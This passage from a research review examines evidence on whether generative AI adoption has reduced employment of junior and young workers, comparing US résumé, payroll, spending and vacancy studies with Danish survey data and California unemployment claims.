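In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, a firm's tasks range from simple to complex. Juniors do the simpler ones and seniors do the rest. AI takes over the simplest tasks, all of which juniors used to do (the displacement effect), and makes juniors faster at the tasks they keep (the productivity effect). Because AI helps juniors more than seniors, juniors can also take over some of the easier senior tasks (the reallocation effect). Acemoglu and Restrepo use "productivity effect" to mean the extra work that comes from higher output,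 which this model leaves out by holding output fixed.

Suppose a firm has ten tasks and each takes ten people. Sixty juniors do the six simplest tasks and 40 seniors do the other four. AI takes over two junior tasks, so the firm needs 20 fewer juniors. It makes juniors 25% more productive at their other four tasks, which now take eight people each, so the firm needs another eight fewer. Juniors then take over one senior task, which employs ten of them:

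60 − 20 − 8 + 10 = 42

To keep all 60 juniors employed, the firm would have to give them almost three of the four senior tasks.

The example assumes that the firm needs a fixed amount of each task. More generally, the number of juniors on a task they keep is multiplied by

ρ(1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here δ is the juniors' productivity gain, and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task for another. The factor ρ is at most 1 and reflects the firm's lower costs. In the example, δ is 0.25, σ is 0 and ρ is 1, which gives 1/1.25 = 0.8. When σ is 1 or less, displacement and productivity both reduce junior employment, so only a large reallocation can keep it from falling. Reallocation is small if AI helps juniors only slightly more than seniors, or if seniors' advantage grows steeply as tasks become harder. If σ is above 1, the firm may expand the tasks AI has made cheaper so much that it needs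 more juniors to do them.

This is compatible with the experiments, which measure how much AI helps people do an assigned task. The experiments can't show whether firms give such tasks to AI instead of to beginners.

The model doesn't explain why senior employment would grow. When σ is 1 or less, it implies that the firm needs the same number of seniors or fewer. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that growing output or changing wages could explain the growth, but growing output would also create junior jobs. The evidence on the separate effects is also mixed. AI-exposed tasks became rarer in adopters' junior job advertisements, but senior tasks did not move into those advertisements.

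### How vacancies identify adopters

Hosseini and Lichtinger use LinkedIn résumés collected by the data company Revelio Labs, covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. Revelio estimates each position's seniority on a seven-level scale, using the job title, employer, industry, and the worker's age and career so far. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the lowest two levels as junior and everything from "associate" upwards as senior, so some of their senior workers may be only a few years into their careers.

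To find adopters, the study searched almost 200 million vacancies for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", and about 603,000 contained at least one. A language model then classified about 132,000 of these as vacancies for "GenAI integrators", people who would build generative AI into the firm's own work. Any firm that had posted at least one integrator vacancy by March 2025 counts as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters make up 3.7% of the firms but have 16% of the employment.

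Firms classed as adopters based on their vacancies seem to have increased their work with AI. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of job descriptions on LinkedIn that mention generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at these firms and 0.7 points at other firms.

But many of the other firms probably use AI too. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that 78% of US firms use it, according to a survey of executives. A Census Bureau survey cited by Kharazian and colleagues gives 18% for late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Even 18% is far above the 3.7% in the résumé data, although both surveys are more recent.

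Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compare firms that recruit people to build AI into their work with a group that includes many firms that simply use chatbots. They argue that this makes their estimates too small, because AI has affected some of the comparison firms too. That is true if those firms also cut junior jobs, but if chatbots led them to hire more juniors, the estimates would be too large.

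### The fall in junior employment

Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to the end of 2022. A gap opened in the first quarter of 2023 and reached about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015, and this trend didn't change in 2023.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also use a triple difference, which compares juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter. They control for changes in junior and senior employment across each industry. They again find a fall of about 9% after six quarters.

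The fall in junior employment was largest in exposed occupations. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment in these occupations, measured relative to less exposed ones, fell about 7% at adopters compared with other firms. Senior employment in exposed occupations continued to rise.

The years before 2023 make this result less convincing. From 2018 to late 2022, exposed junior jobs at adopters gained about 14 log points on the same measure, and the later fall reversed half of that gain. A hiring boom followed by a correction could produce this pattern without AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger reject that explanation because total junior employment at adopters did not rise relative to other firms before 2023, but junior employment in the exposed jobs did. Their controls account for a boom across a whole industry, but not for one limited to the adopters in it.

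The event study measures time from each firm's first integrator vacancy. In the eight quarters before that vacancy, junior employment does not differ significantly from that at other firms. It starts to fall about two quarters after the vacancy and is 8% lower after eight quarters. Senior employment shows no comparable fall.

### Did the fall begin too early?

Before 2023, about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator vacancy. At that rate, roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters had posted one by the end of 2022. The simple comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it first advertised in 2025. So when junior employment at the adopters began to fall in early 2023, most of these firms had not yet adopted AI by this measure.

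Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that firms may have cut hiring in anticipation. If a manager expects AI to do a junior's work in two years, it may be cheaper to leave the post empty now than to dismiss someone later. They note that mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls began rising in late 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. Several large companies also announced changes to hiring in early 2023 and gave AI as the reason. But they can't test this explanation directly, and they say the fall could be temporary if firms expected too much of AI.

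Anticipation could explain the early start of the decline, but it fits poorly with the event study. If firms had cut junior hiring long before they adopted AI, junior employment should have fallen before the first integrator vacancy, but it fell only afterwards. The event study also implies a much smaller fall than 9% by mid-2024, because few adopters were eight quarters past their first vacancy by then.

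### Adopters differ from other firms

The average adopter employs 546 people, compared with 108 at other firms. About 52% of adopters are in information or professional services, compared with 22% of other firms. Adopters' juniors are about twice as likely as juniors elsewhere to work in highly exposed occupations (47% against 22%). Firms like these could have cut junior hiring in 2023 because of higher interest rates or the end of the technology boom.

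Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether adopters had been more sensitive to earlier changes in monetary policy. After unexpected interest rate rises between 2015 and 2021, junior employment did not fall more at adopters than at other firms. Together with the industry controls, this result makes a simple interest rate explanation less likely.

A general slowdown in hiring at these firms is harder to rule out. From early 2023, adopters posted fewer vacancies relative to other firms, and the vacancy data don't separate junior from senior jobs. The averages for adopters also imply that they hire about 7% of their junior workforce and 5% of their senior workforce each quarter, so an equal percentage cut in hiring would shrink the junior workforce more. But if adopters hired 20% fewer people at both levels for six quarters, junior employment would fall only about 2% behind senior employment. Hiring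 must have fallen much more for juniors to produce the 9% gap. This could happen because of AI or because firms under pressure stop training beginners.

Another possible weakness of résumé data is that young people may be slow to add a new job to LinkedIn. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the data in May 2025 and again in April 2026, so even the latest jobs in the study had about a year to appear. Delays would also have to be longer at adopters than at other firms to create the gap. Slow updating is therefore unlikely to explain a fall that began in early 2023.

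### Chatbot use in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers about AI in late 2023 and late 2024. The surveys covered 11 exposed Danish occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers, and about 25,000 people answered each time. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

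By the second survey, 43% of workers had employers that encouraged them to use chatbots. Among workers whose employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one at work, compared with about 41% of those whose employer did none of these.

Encouraging chatbot use made no detectable difference to a workplace's total employment, and the 95% confidence interval rules out effects larger than 2%. The share of staff aged 22 to 25 didn't change relative to other workplaces either, and the interval rules out effects larger than a third of a percentage point. None of the results for individual occupations is statistically significant, but they are much less precise.

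Employment of young people did fall in many exposed Danish occupations, including software development, law and marketing. Across all 11 occupations, their share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a starting level of about 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate the most that encouraged chatbot use could have contributed by assuming the largest fall consistent with their estimates at every workplace that encouraged it:

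0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

This is less than a quarter of the total fall. The group makes up 8% of staff, so a third of a percentage point is about 4% of it. A 9% fall like the one among US juniors would therefore be hard to reconcile with the Danish results, although the US study sorts workers by rank and the Danish one by age.

Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that Danish employers responded to chatbots by reorganising work instead of changing the number of staff. Among chatbot users, 85% spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% had taken on new kinds of task where the employer had promoted AI, compared with about 8% where it had not. These tasks included checking AI output and building chatbots into existing work.

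The study found no effect on chatbot users' earnings or hours, and can rule out average effects above 2%. Where employers encouraged chatbots, users earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but this gap existed before ChatGPT. Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and by December 2024 they worked more in their latest occupation, by about 4% of a full-time job. This may be because chatbots help people enter new occupations, or because newcomers find them especially useful.

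Selection is less of a concern here than in the US study, because a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation within an occupation in whether firms encourage chatbots. But many people in the comparison group also used chatbots, which makes an effect harder to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard also acknowledge that if all employers cut junior hiring because they expected AI to improve, comparing workplaces would not reveal it.

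The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. Bonin and colleagues, who followed Danish firms until late 2025, found that employment at adopters had fallen well below its earlier trend. They define adoption differently, so the later date may not be the only reason their result differs.

### What firms' spending on AI shows

Payments for AI tools are another measure of adoption. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a business payments company, to study firms that hired freelancers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of these firms had stopped spending on such sites. Over roughly the same period, payments to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85% of all spending in the sample.

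Stevens compared firms by the share of their spending that went to freelance sites before ChatGPT's release. Among the firms that had relied most on these sites, AI spending rose by only about $0.03 for each dollar cut from freelance spending. In the next group, it rose by $0.30. Stevens interprets this as a very large cost saving.

At least part of the fall may simply reflect large projects ending. A firm that spends most of its money on freelancers in one quarter may be in the middle of such a project, and sorting firms by their spending in a single quarter picks out many of these cases. Stevens also acknowledges that freelance spending at the most dependent firms was already following a different path in late 2021. The calculation leaves out AI bought from Google or Microsoft and the cost of staff who make the tools work. It also covers only freelancers, so it can't show what happened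 to junior employees.

Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's payment data to Revelio's workforce records for 21,559 firms. They count a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. In the high-spending group, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, total employment grew by 10% and entry-level employment by 12%. The table shows how different these firms were before adoption and how the makeup of their staff changed afterwards.

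| | Never adopted | Low spending | High spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median staff growth in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | none or little | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in entry-level share of staff | not applicable | −0.5 points | +1.1 points |

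Because adopters were already growing faster, Kharazian and colleagues compare them with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. Later adopters are a much better comparison group than firms that never adopted, but using them doesn't fully solve the problem. In the high-spending group, adopters' employment already differed significantly from later adopters' in three of the 11 pre-adoption months the researchers tested.

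The size of the gain is another reason to doubt that AI caused it. High-spending firms were 57% larger than the comparison firms after two years, though this estimate is imprecise. For a firm with 27 staff, that means about 15 more people, while its initial AI bill was about $900 a month. AI would have to raise sales a great deal to pay for them. A new round of investment could pay for both AI tools and new staff, and about 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 10% of other firms.

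PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* quotes Kharazian's reply that growth speeds up after adoption even when the firms compared had been growing at similar rates. But growth would also speed up if firms adopted AI just as they raised money to expand. The employment gains are statistically significant only in the information sector, where many such firms operate. In Ramp's own summary, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian describes the work as unfinished and plans to update it.

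The low-spending group is closer in size to the adopters in the US résumé study. Its total employment didn't change, but the entry-level share fell by half a percentage point and the share of managers rose by about 0.7 points. This shift is in the same direction as Hosseini and Lichtinger's result but much smaller.

### Why exposure and adoption studies can differ

Exposure studies compare types of job, while adoption studies compare employers. Either can show a large gap where the other shows none. The table gives three invented cases, in which all four groups of jobs start the same size.

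| Change in employment | All firms cut exposed jobs | Adopters take rivals' customers | Adopters replace staff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters, exposed jobs | −10% | 0% | −20% |
| Adopters, less exposed jobs | +5% | +15% | +5% |
| Other firms, exposed jobs | −10% | −20% | 0% |
| Other firms, less exposed jobs | +5% | −5% | +5% |
| Gap between exposed and less exposed jobs | −15 points | −15 points | −15 points |
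| Gap between adopters and other firms | 0 points | +20 points | −10 points |

An exposure study would find the same 15-point loss in all three cases, but an adoption study would find no effect in the first, a gain in the second and a loss in the third.

The Danish results and Bergeaud and colleagues' French results resemble the first case, which could arise because all employers expect AI to take over exposed work or because something unrelated to AI reduced demand for that work. In the second case, AI causes the loss of exposed jobs, but at firms that don't use it. Some of the growth that Kharazian and colleagues found at adopters may have come at the expense of rivals in this way.

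The adoption studies also reach different results, partly because they count very different firms as adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger use Revelio's records and count its lowest two levels as junior, as do Kharazian and colleagues, so how they measure seniority can't explain much of the difference. But Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are mostly large employers that recruit AI specialists, while Kharazian and colleagues find the biggest gains at small, fast-growing firms that spend heavily on AI per employee. The Danish study covers workplaces that encourage people to use chatbots. A company that hires engineers to automate its document checks has an obvious reason to take on fewer juniors, but one that gives its existing staff a chatbot may not.

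## Which skills and levels of education gain or lose?

A company that automates its document checks may stop hiring beginners, graduates, or people whose main skill is careful reading. These groups overlap heavily in office work, so a fall in young people's employment could reflect a fall in graduates' employment.

Earlier office technology favoured graduates. Computers took over work that followed fixed rules and increased demand for people who did more complex work. Middle-skilled jobs declined, while highly skilled jobs and low-paid service jobs grew. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who review this research, note that graduates' pay advantage rose in the 1980s mainly among less experienced workers, although changes in the supply of graduates may explain that.

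Generative AI can write, program and analyse, tasks that earlier software left largely to graduates. Even so, graduates have gained more than other workers on some measures, including wages in exposed industries and jobs in places with many AI vacancies. Payroll records show less favourable outcomes for people just starting their careers.

### Does AI do the task or help with it?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether it matters how people use AI. For each occupation, they took the share of related Claude conversations that Anthropic classified as automation and the share it classified as complementary. They then ran one regression for each age group:

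*g* = *a* + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*U* + *e*

*g* is again an occupation's percentage change in employment since November 2022. *A* is the automation share, *C* is the complementary share and *U* is the overall amount of Claude use, all measured in standard deviations. The two shares can vary separately because some conversations fit neither category. The table gives *b*₁ and *b*₂ in percentage points, first with usage data released in March 2025 and then with three later releases that also include business use.

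| Age | Automation, March 2025 | Automation, later data | Complementary, March 2025 | Complementary, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | −8.4 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | −4.1 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Where automation use is one standard deviation higher, employment growth is almost 10 points lower among the youngest workers and almost the same among those over 40. The estimates for both age groups under 31 are statistically significant in both datasets. Complementary use is associated with 2.4 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49, and this estimate is also significant.

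It is unclear whether complementary use helps young workers. The estimate for them changes sign between the two sets of data and is not distinguishable from zero in either. In the March 2025 data, young people's employment grew fast in the occupations with the highest share of complementary use, but the later data show no clear pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the contrast by age their most direct evidence of how AI affects employment. A slump in office work could produce this contrast without AI only if it hit young people mainly in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude.

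Hosseini and Lichtinger found that automation use is most common in junior occupations. They matched Anthropic's data to the typical seniority of 387 occupations. Automation made up more than half of the classified conversations in junior occupations, but 40% in senior ones. This fits their model, in which AI takes over the simplest tasks. But it also means that another cause of reduced hiring in junior occupations could be mistaken for an effect of automation.

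The classification isn't very stable. Office supervisors are listed among the occupations with the most automation in the March 2025 data, but among those with the most complementary use in the later data. General maintenance workers rank near the top for complementary use in the first release, although a chatbot can do little of their work. An occupation's high complementary share can be based on very few conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they left out occupations with little Claude use, so those occupations don't seem to account for the pattern.

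The gain among older workers may also have other causes. Chief executives and registered nurses are among the occupations with the most complementary use in the first release. Demand for nurses depends much more on the number of patients than on chatbots.

### Knowledge from books and knowledge from practice

Codified knowledge can be written down and taught, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as sensing that a client is unhappy or hearing that a machine is about to fail. A language model learns mostly from text, so it should replace codified knowledge more easily. New graduates have much codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, which would explain why AI could hurt them and help their older colleagues.

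Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their measure of codified and tacit knowledge in two different ways. In the main text, they base codified knowledge on the education an occupation requires, and tacit knowledge on the required work experience and on-the-job training, supplementing each with information from O\*NET. In the appendix, they use an AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to rate 7,514 job titles and descriptions from 1 to 10 for both kinds of knowledge. They then average the ratings by occupation and sort occupations into four groups, according to whether they score above or below the mean on each kind.

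Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Among older workers, it has grown faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. The result for older workers holds after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the result for younger workers is no longer statistically significant.

The result for codified knowledge adds little to the finding that young people have lost ground in exposed occupations, because programming, data analysis and record-keeping, which the model's instructions list as codified, also have high exposure scores. The instructions list customer service as an example of tacit knowledge, yet young customer service representatives have lost jobs while older ones have gained them. In that occupation, a worker's own experience seems to matter more than the kind of knowledge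 the job is supposed to need.

If AI replaces codified knowledge, it may also make tacit knowledge harder to acquire. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite theoretical work in which beginners do routine tasks in exchange for training. A law firm may be willing to teach a trainee to handle clients because the trainee also reviews contracts cheaply. Once AI can review the contracts, the firm has less reason to take on the trainee, even though it will still need experienced lawyers in ten years.

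### Is the cause AI or education?

Education weakens the results of Brynjolfsson and colleagues more than any other control they tried. When they controlled for the share of each occupation's workers who had a degree in 2017, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles shrank from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points for 22–25-year-olds. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

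Education may be another explanation for the gap. Recent graduates studied during the pandemic, and if they learned less than earlier graduates, employers may want fewer of them regardless of AI. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so they would then employ fewer young people. In that case, the control removes an effect unrelated to AI, and 9 points is the better estimate.

But AI may replace some young workers, such as accountants, because it can do what their courses teach. If so, occupations with many graduates would lose the most young workers, and controlling for the share of graduates would remove part of AI's own effect. The better estimate would then be 18 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

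The data are too imprecise to show where in this range the answer lies. The standard error of the 9.1-point gap is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to more than 19 points and includes the original estimate.

The comparison is also difficult because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates. The regression therefore has to extrapolate beyond the data to estimate how an unexposed occupation made up mostly of graduates would have fared. The middle quintile is a more useful comparison because it includes graduate jobs such as secondary school teaching. The table compares the most exposed quintile with the least exposed and middle quintiles, using differences between the published estimates for 22–25-year-olds.

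| Controls | Gap to least exposed quintile | Gap to middle quintile |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −16.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −14.0 |
| Share of graduates, interest rates and remote work | −8.0 | −13.6 |

Most of the gap with the middle quintile of exposure remains after controlling for education. This also holds for the larger set of firms with records since 2021, where the control reduces the gap from 19.3 to 15.5 points. The study gives no standard errors for these differences, and teachers and nurses are an imperfect comparison for accountants because demand for them depends on the number of pupils and patients. Still, much of the apparent effect of the education control comes from the comparison with the least exposed jobs, most of which are manual.

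Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at occupations with many and few graduates. Where at least 70% of workers have a degree, employment fell overall and exposure made little difference. This fits a general problem with graduate jobs better than an effect of AI. But none of these occupations are in the least exposed quintile, so their exposure varies less.

In occupations where at most 30% of workers have a degree, employment rose overall but fell in those most exposed to AI. Worse university teaching during the pandemic can't explain that fall, because few of these workers are graduates. Employment trends differ by exposure for workers up to age 30, not only for the youngest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

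Women are more exposed than men in every age group. At ages 22 to 25, 66% of women in the payroll sample work in the two most exposed quintiles, compared with 51% of men, but the shares in the American Community Survey are only 41% and 34%.

### Have graduates done worse than other young people?

Unemployment rose by similar amounts among graduates and non-graduates aged 22 to 27 over the last two to three years, according to *Class of 2026* by the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank. If AI mainly replaced what people learn at university, graduates should have done worse. Their jobs are also more exposed to AI, with a mean score of 1.00 compared with −0.61 for non-graduates, on a scale where the average occupation scores zero. The institute concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness in the labour market.

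This is good evidence that something other than AI has hurt young people, because non-graduates have lost ground despite their low exposure to AI. It is weaker evidence that AI has not hurt graduates, because those who settle for less exposed jobs still count as employed and may take jobs that non-graduates would otherwise have had. But the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and is lower than it was after the 2008 financial crisis.

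The Economic Policy Institute also points out that the four occupational groups that employ 85% of young graduates have grown since 2023. Employment rose by 3.1% in professional occupations and by 4.9% in management, business and finance. But these figures cover workers of all ages, so employment among young workers could still have fallen.

Graduates' outcomes varied with the university they attended. Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model rate universities from 1 (the most elite) to 5 (the least selective), then repeated their comparison of adopters with other firms for the juniors from each tier. The relative decline was largest for juniors from third-tier universities, smaller for those from the second and fourth tiers, and smallest for those from the top and bottom tiers.

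Juniors from better universities hold more exposed jobs, so exposure could explain the small losses in the bottom tier but not those in the top tier. Graduates of elite universities may have skills that are harder to replace, or employers that reduce junior hiring may cut their most prestigious recruitment programmes last. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Which tasks disappear from job advertisements

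Occupational data can't show whether the work itself is changing for those who still get hired. To study this, Hosseini and Lichtinger took 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms. A language model read each one and picked the O\*NET tasks it required, typically about eight. They then measured how often each task appeared in junior and senior advertisements before and after the start of 2023:

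growth = 200 × (after − before) / (after + before)

If a task appears in 30% of a firm's junior advertisements for an occupation before 2023 and 20% afterwards, its growth is 200 × (−10) / 50 = −40%. An ordinary percentage change would be −33%, but this measure also works for tasks that didn't appear in the earlier period.

For each standard deviation increase in a task's exposure to AI, its growth in junior job advertisements was about 4 percentage points lower at firms that adopted AI than at other firms. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks is 15 to 17 points. In senior advertisements, exposed tasks became slightly more common at adopting firms, but the change was not statistically significant.

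The evidence is only suggestive. The junior result on its own is significant only at the 10% level. The difference between juniors and seniors is 6 to 7 points, and chance would produce one that large about 5% to 7% of the time. The difference holds within the same firm and occupation, so it doesn't simply reflect firms advertising for fewer programmers and more nurses.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured how much of the change comes from each source. They drew 9.4 million advertisements from all sectors of the US economy between January 2021 and June 2025, and had a language model judge how far AI could speed up the tasks in each. They sorted the advertisements into cells by occupation, industry and seniority, and split the change in average exposure into three parts:

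Δ*E* = Σ *e*Δ*w* + Σ *w*Δ*e* + Σ Δ*w*Δ*e*

Here *w* is a cell's share of all advertisements at the start, *e* is its exposure at the start, and Δ is the change in each. The first part measures a shift towards different jobs, the second measures changes in the tasks of the same jobs, and the third measures the two together.

Suppose half of all job advertisements are for copywriters, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2. The copywriters' share then falls to 40%, and their exposure falls to 0.5 because employers ask for less drafting and more client work. Average exposure falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The shift towards nurses contributes −0.04 and the change in copywriters' tasks contributes −0.05. The third part adds back 0.01, because copywriters make up a smaller share of advertisements when their tasks change.

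The exposure of advertised jobs to generative AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs advertised account for 52% of the decline, changes within jobs for 39.5%, and a third component for the rest. Among senior advertisements, the change in mix accounts for 71%. Among junior ones, all three components contribute substantially, so beginners face a different set of vacancies and different work within the jobs that remain.

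Wang and colleagues also found that, on average, advertisements for senior jobs contain more work exposed to AI than those for junior jobs. Exposure alone therefore doesn't explain why junior workers have lost more. How AI is used and the value of experience may matter more than the number of tasks AI can speed up.

The study has no comparison group without AI, so it can't show what caused the decline. A slump in hiring by banks and software companies would also shift advertisements away from exposed jobs. Such a slump is less likely to explain changes within the same occupation, industry and level of seniority, though those changes could partly reflect employers using chatbots to write advertisements.

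### Which skills employers and clients want less

Studies of job vacancies differ on whether employers want fewer people in the occupations AI could replace. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a 2025 World Bank working paper by Liu, Wang and Yu, divides US occupations at the median of a score for how easily AI could replace their workers. After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements for the more replaceable half fell by an average of 12% relative to the other half. The gap grew from 6% in the first year to 18% by the third.

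In contrast, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found little sign of a decline in exposed occupations beyond the general slowdown in hiring. Different measures may partly explain the disagreement. Exposure scores include jobs that AI mainly helps people do, whereas Liu and colleagues try to isolate jobs in which AI can replace workers. This would match the payroll results, in which automating uses of AI are associated with falling employment among young workers but complementary uses are not.

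The experience a job requires also seems to matter. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2025 study by Simon, which found that advertisements for entry-level jobs had fallen by more than 35% since January 2023. A 10-point increase in an occupation's exposure predicted 11% fewer entry-level advertisements but 7% more senior ones. The skills an occupation uses don't easily explain this difference on their own, because beginners and senior staff in the same occupation use many of the same skills.

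Freelancers' losses depend on which skills they sell. Wang and colleagues report that studies of online freelance markets generally find lower demand or earnings in work that AI can easily automate, such as writing and translation. Freelancers may be especially vulnerable because clients often hire them for a single task. An employed translator can take on other duties when AI produces the first draft, but a client who is satisfied with that draft has no reason to hire a freelancer.

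## Does the adjustment come through hiring, layoffs or pay?

A company can shrink a group of employees much as a client stops using freelancers, because some people leave every year and the group gets smaller if the company hires too few replacements. Economists call the number of people in a group a stock, and the numbers who join and leave it flows:

employment next year = employment this year × (1 + *h* − *s*)

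Here *h* is the hiring rate and *s* is the separation rate, which covers everyone who leaves, whether they resign, retire or lose their job. If both rates are 20% a year, employment doesn't change. If the hiring rate drops to 15% and the separation rate stays at 20%, employment shrinks by 5% a year.

An age group also loses people as they age out of it and gains people as they age into it. The figures below are invented and cover three groups of 100 workers over a year.

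| | Aged 22–25, exposed jobs | Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | Aged 35–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the firm | −30 | −30 | −15 |
| Grow out of the age group | −25 | −25 | −17 |
| Grow into the age group | +5 | +20 | +17 |
| Join the firm | +50 | +35 | +15 |
| **Workers at the end of the year** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| If hiring falls by a fifth | 90 | 93 | 97 |
| If hiring and departures both fall by a fifth | 96 | 99 | 100 |

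A general cut in hiring, even one unrelated to AI, shrinks the young exposed group most. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so few people already hold such a job when they turn 22, whereas a warehouse may hire people at 18. If fewer people also leave their jobs, the older group can stay at 100, but the young exposed group still shrinks because workers leave it when they turn 26 and employers hire too few people to replace them.

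Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown could hit exposed young workers harder for this reason. They reply that firms have cut hiring of these workers below the rate needed to maintain the group, and haven't done so for other workers. But the last row of the table shows that a slowdown across the whole labour market can produce nearly the same result. Their better evidence is that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, where exposed and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new hires. The sample of 18–21-year-olds is smaller, though, and its employment figures are more volatile.

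### Hiring and departures in the payroll records

In the ADP records, the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed quintiles opened because hiring rates diverged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears at a firm who wasn't there the month before, and a separation when someone who was there no longer appears. They add up twelve months of each and divide by the number of staff a year earlier. Since 2022 both rates have fallen at every age, in the most and least exposed quintiles alike. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed, so departures don't explain the gap. Tucker also finds fewer young hires in Census data, and junior hiring has fallen at firms that adopt AI.

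The two quintiles had also diverged before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, hiring fell less and separations fell more in the most exposed jobs. Both rates had largely returned to their earlier levels by 2022.

Total separations in the ADP data include resignations as well as layoffs, so they can fall even while layoffs rise. Suppose 25 workers resign from a firm in one year and the firm lays off five. If 18 resign and the firm lays off eight the next year, total separations fall from 30 to 26 while layoffs rise by 60%.

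Résumé data help to separate workers who move to another job from those who leave without one. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, used Revelio's records to compare more and less exposed occupations within the same firm. They found that after ChatGPT's release, the annual separation rate fell by 3.0 percentage points more in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure than in those at the 10th, a difference equal to about 19% of the rate's earlier average. A larger fall in moves to another job within 90 days accounts for 2.8 of those points. The share of workers who left and had no new job within 90 days didn't change significantly.

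These results suggest that people in exposed jobs are staying in them, with no sign of a hidden rise in layoffs. But someone who loses a job may leave it listed as current on their online profile until they find another, so résumés are a poor record of short spells out of work.

### Unemployment claims in California

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) looked for layoffs more directly in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. Californians who lose a job through no fault of their own can claim up to $450 a week in unemployment insurance if they earned enough beforehand, and they state their last occupation when they apply. The researchers matched these occupations to the β exposure scores and classed the top quarter, with scores of at least 0.49, as highly exposed.

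They found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19, but the increase is not statistically significant. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which updates the figures monthly, shows a seasonally adjusted three-month average of about 49,800 claims from these occupations in October 2026, down 1.3% from the month before.

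Among people with a bachelor's degree, however, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims by graduates in less exposed occupations rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50%. They also rose sharply in the information and professional services industries.

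Part of the jump to July 2023 is probably seasonal, since claims had also peaked the previous July. Claims by more and less exposed graduates were already on different paths before ChatGPT, as Hyman and colleagues explain in their technical appendix. Their comparison also has only one figure per group each month, so they can't calculate standard errors. They consider the contrast between exposed workers in the Bay Area and those elsewhere in California some of their strongest evidence, because the two groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT. But a slump confined to technology companies would also hit the Bay Area hardest, and they say they can't separate the effect of AI from that of the end of the technology hiring boom.

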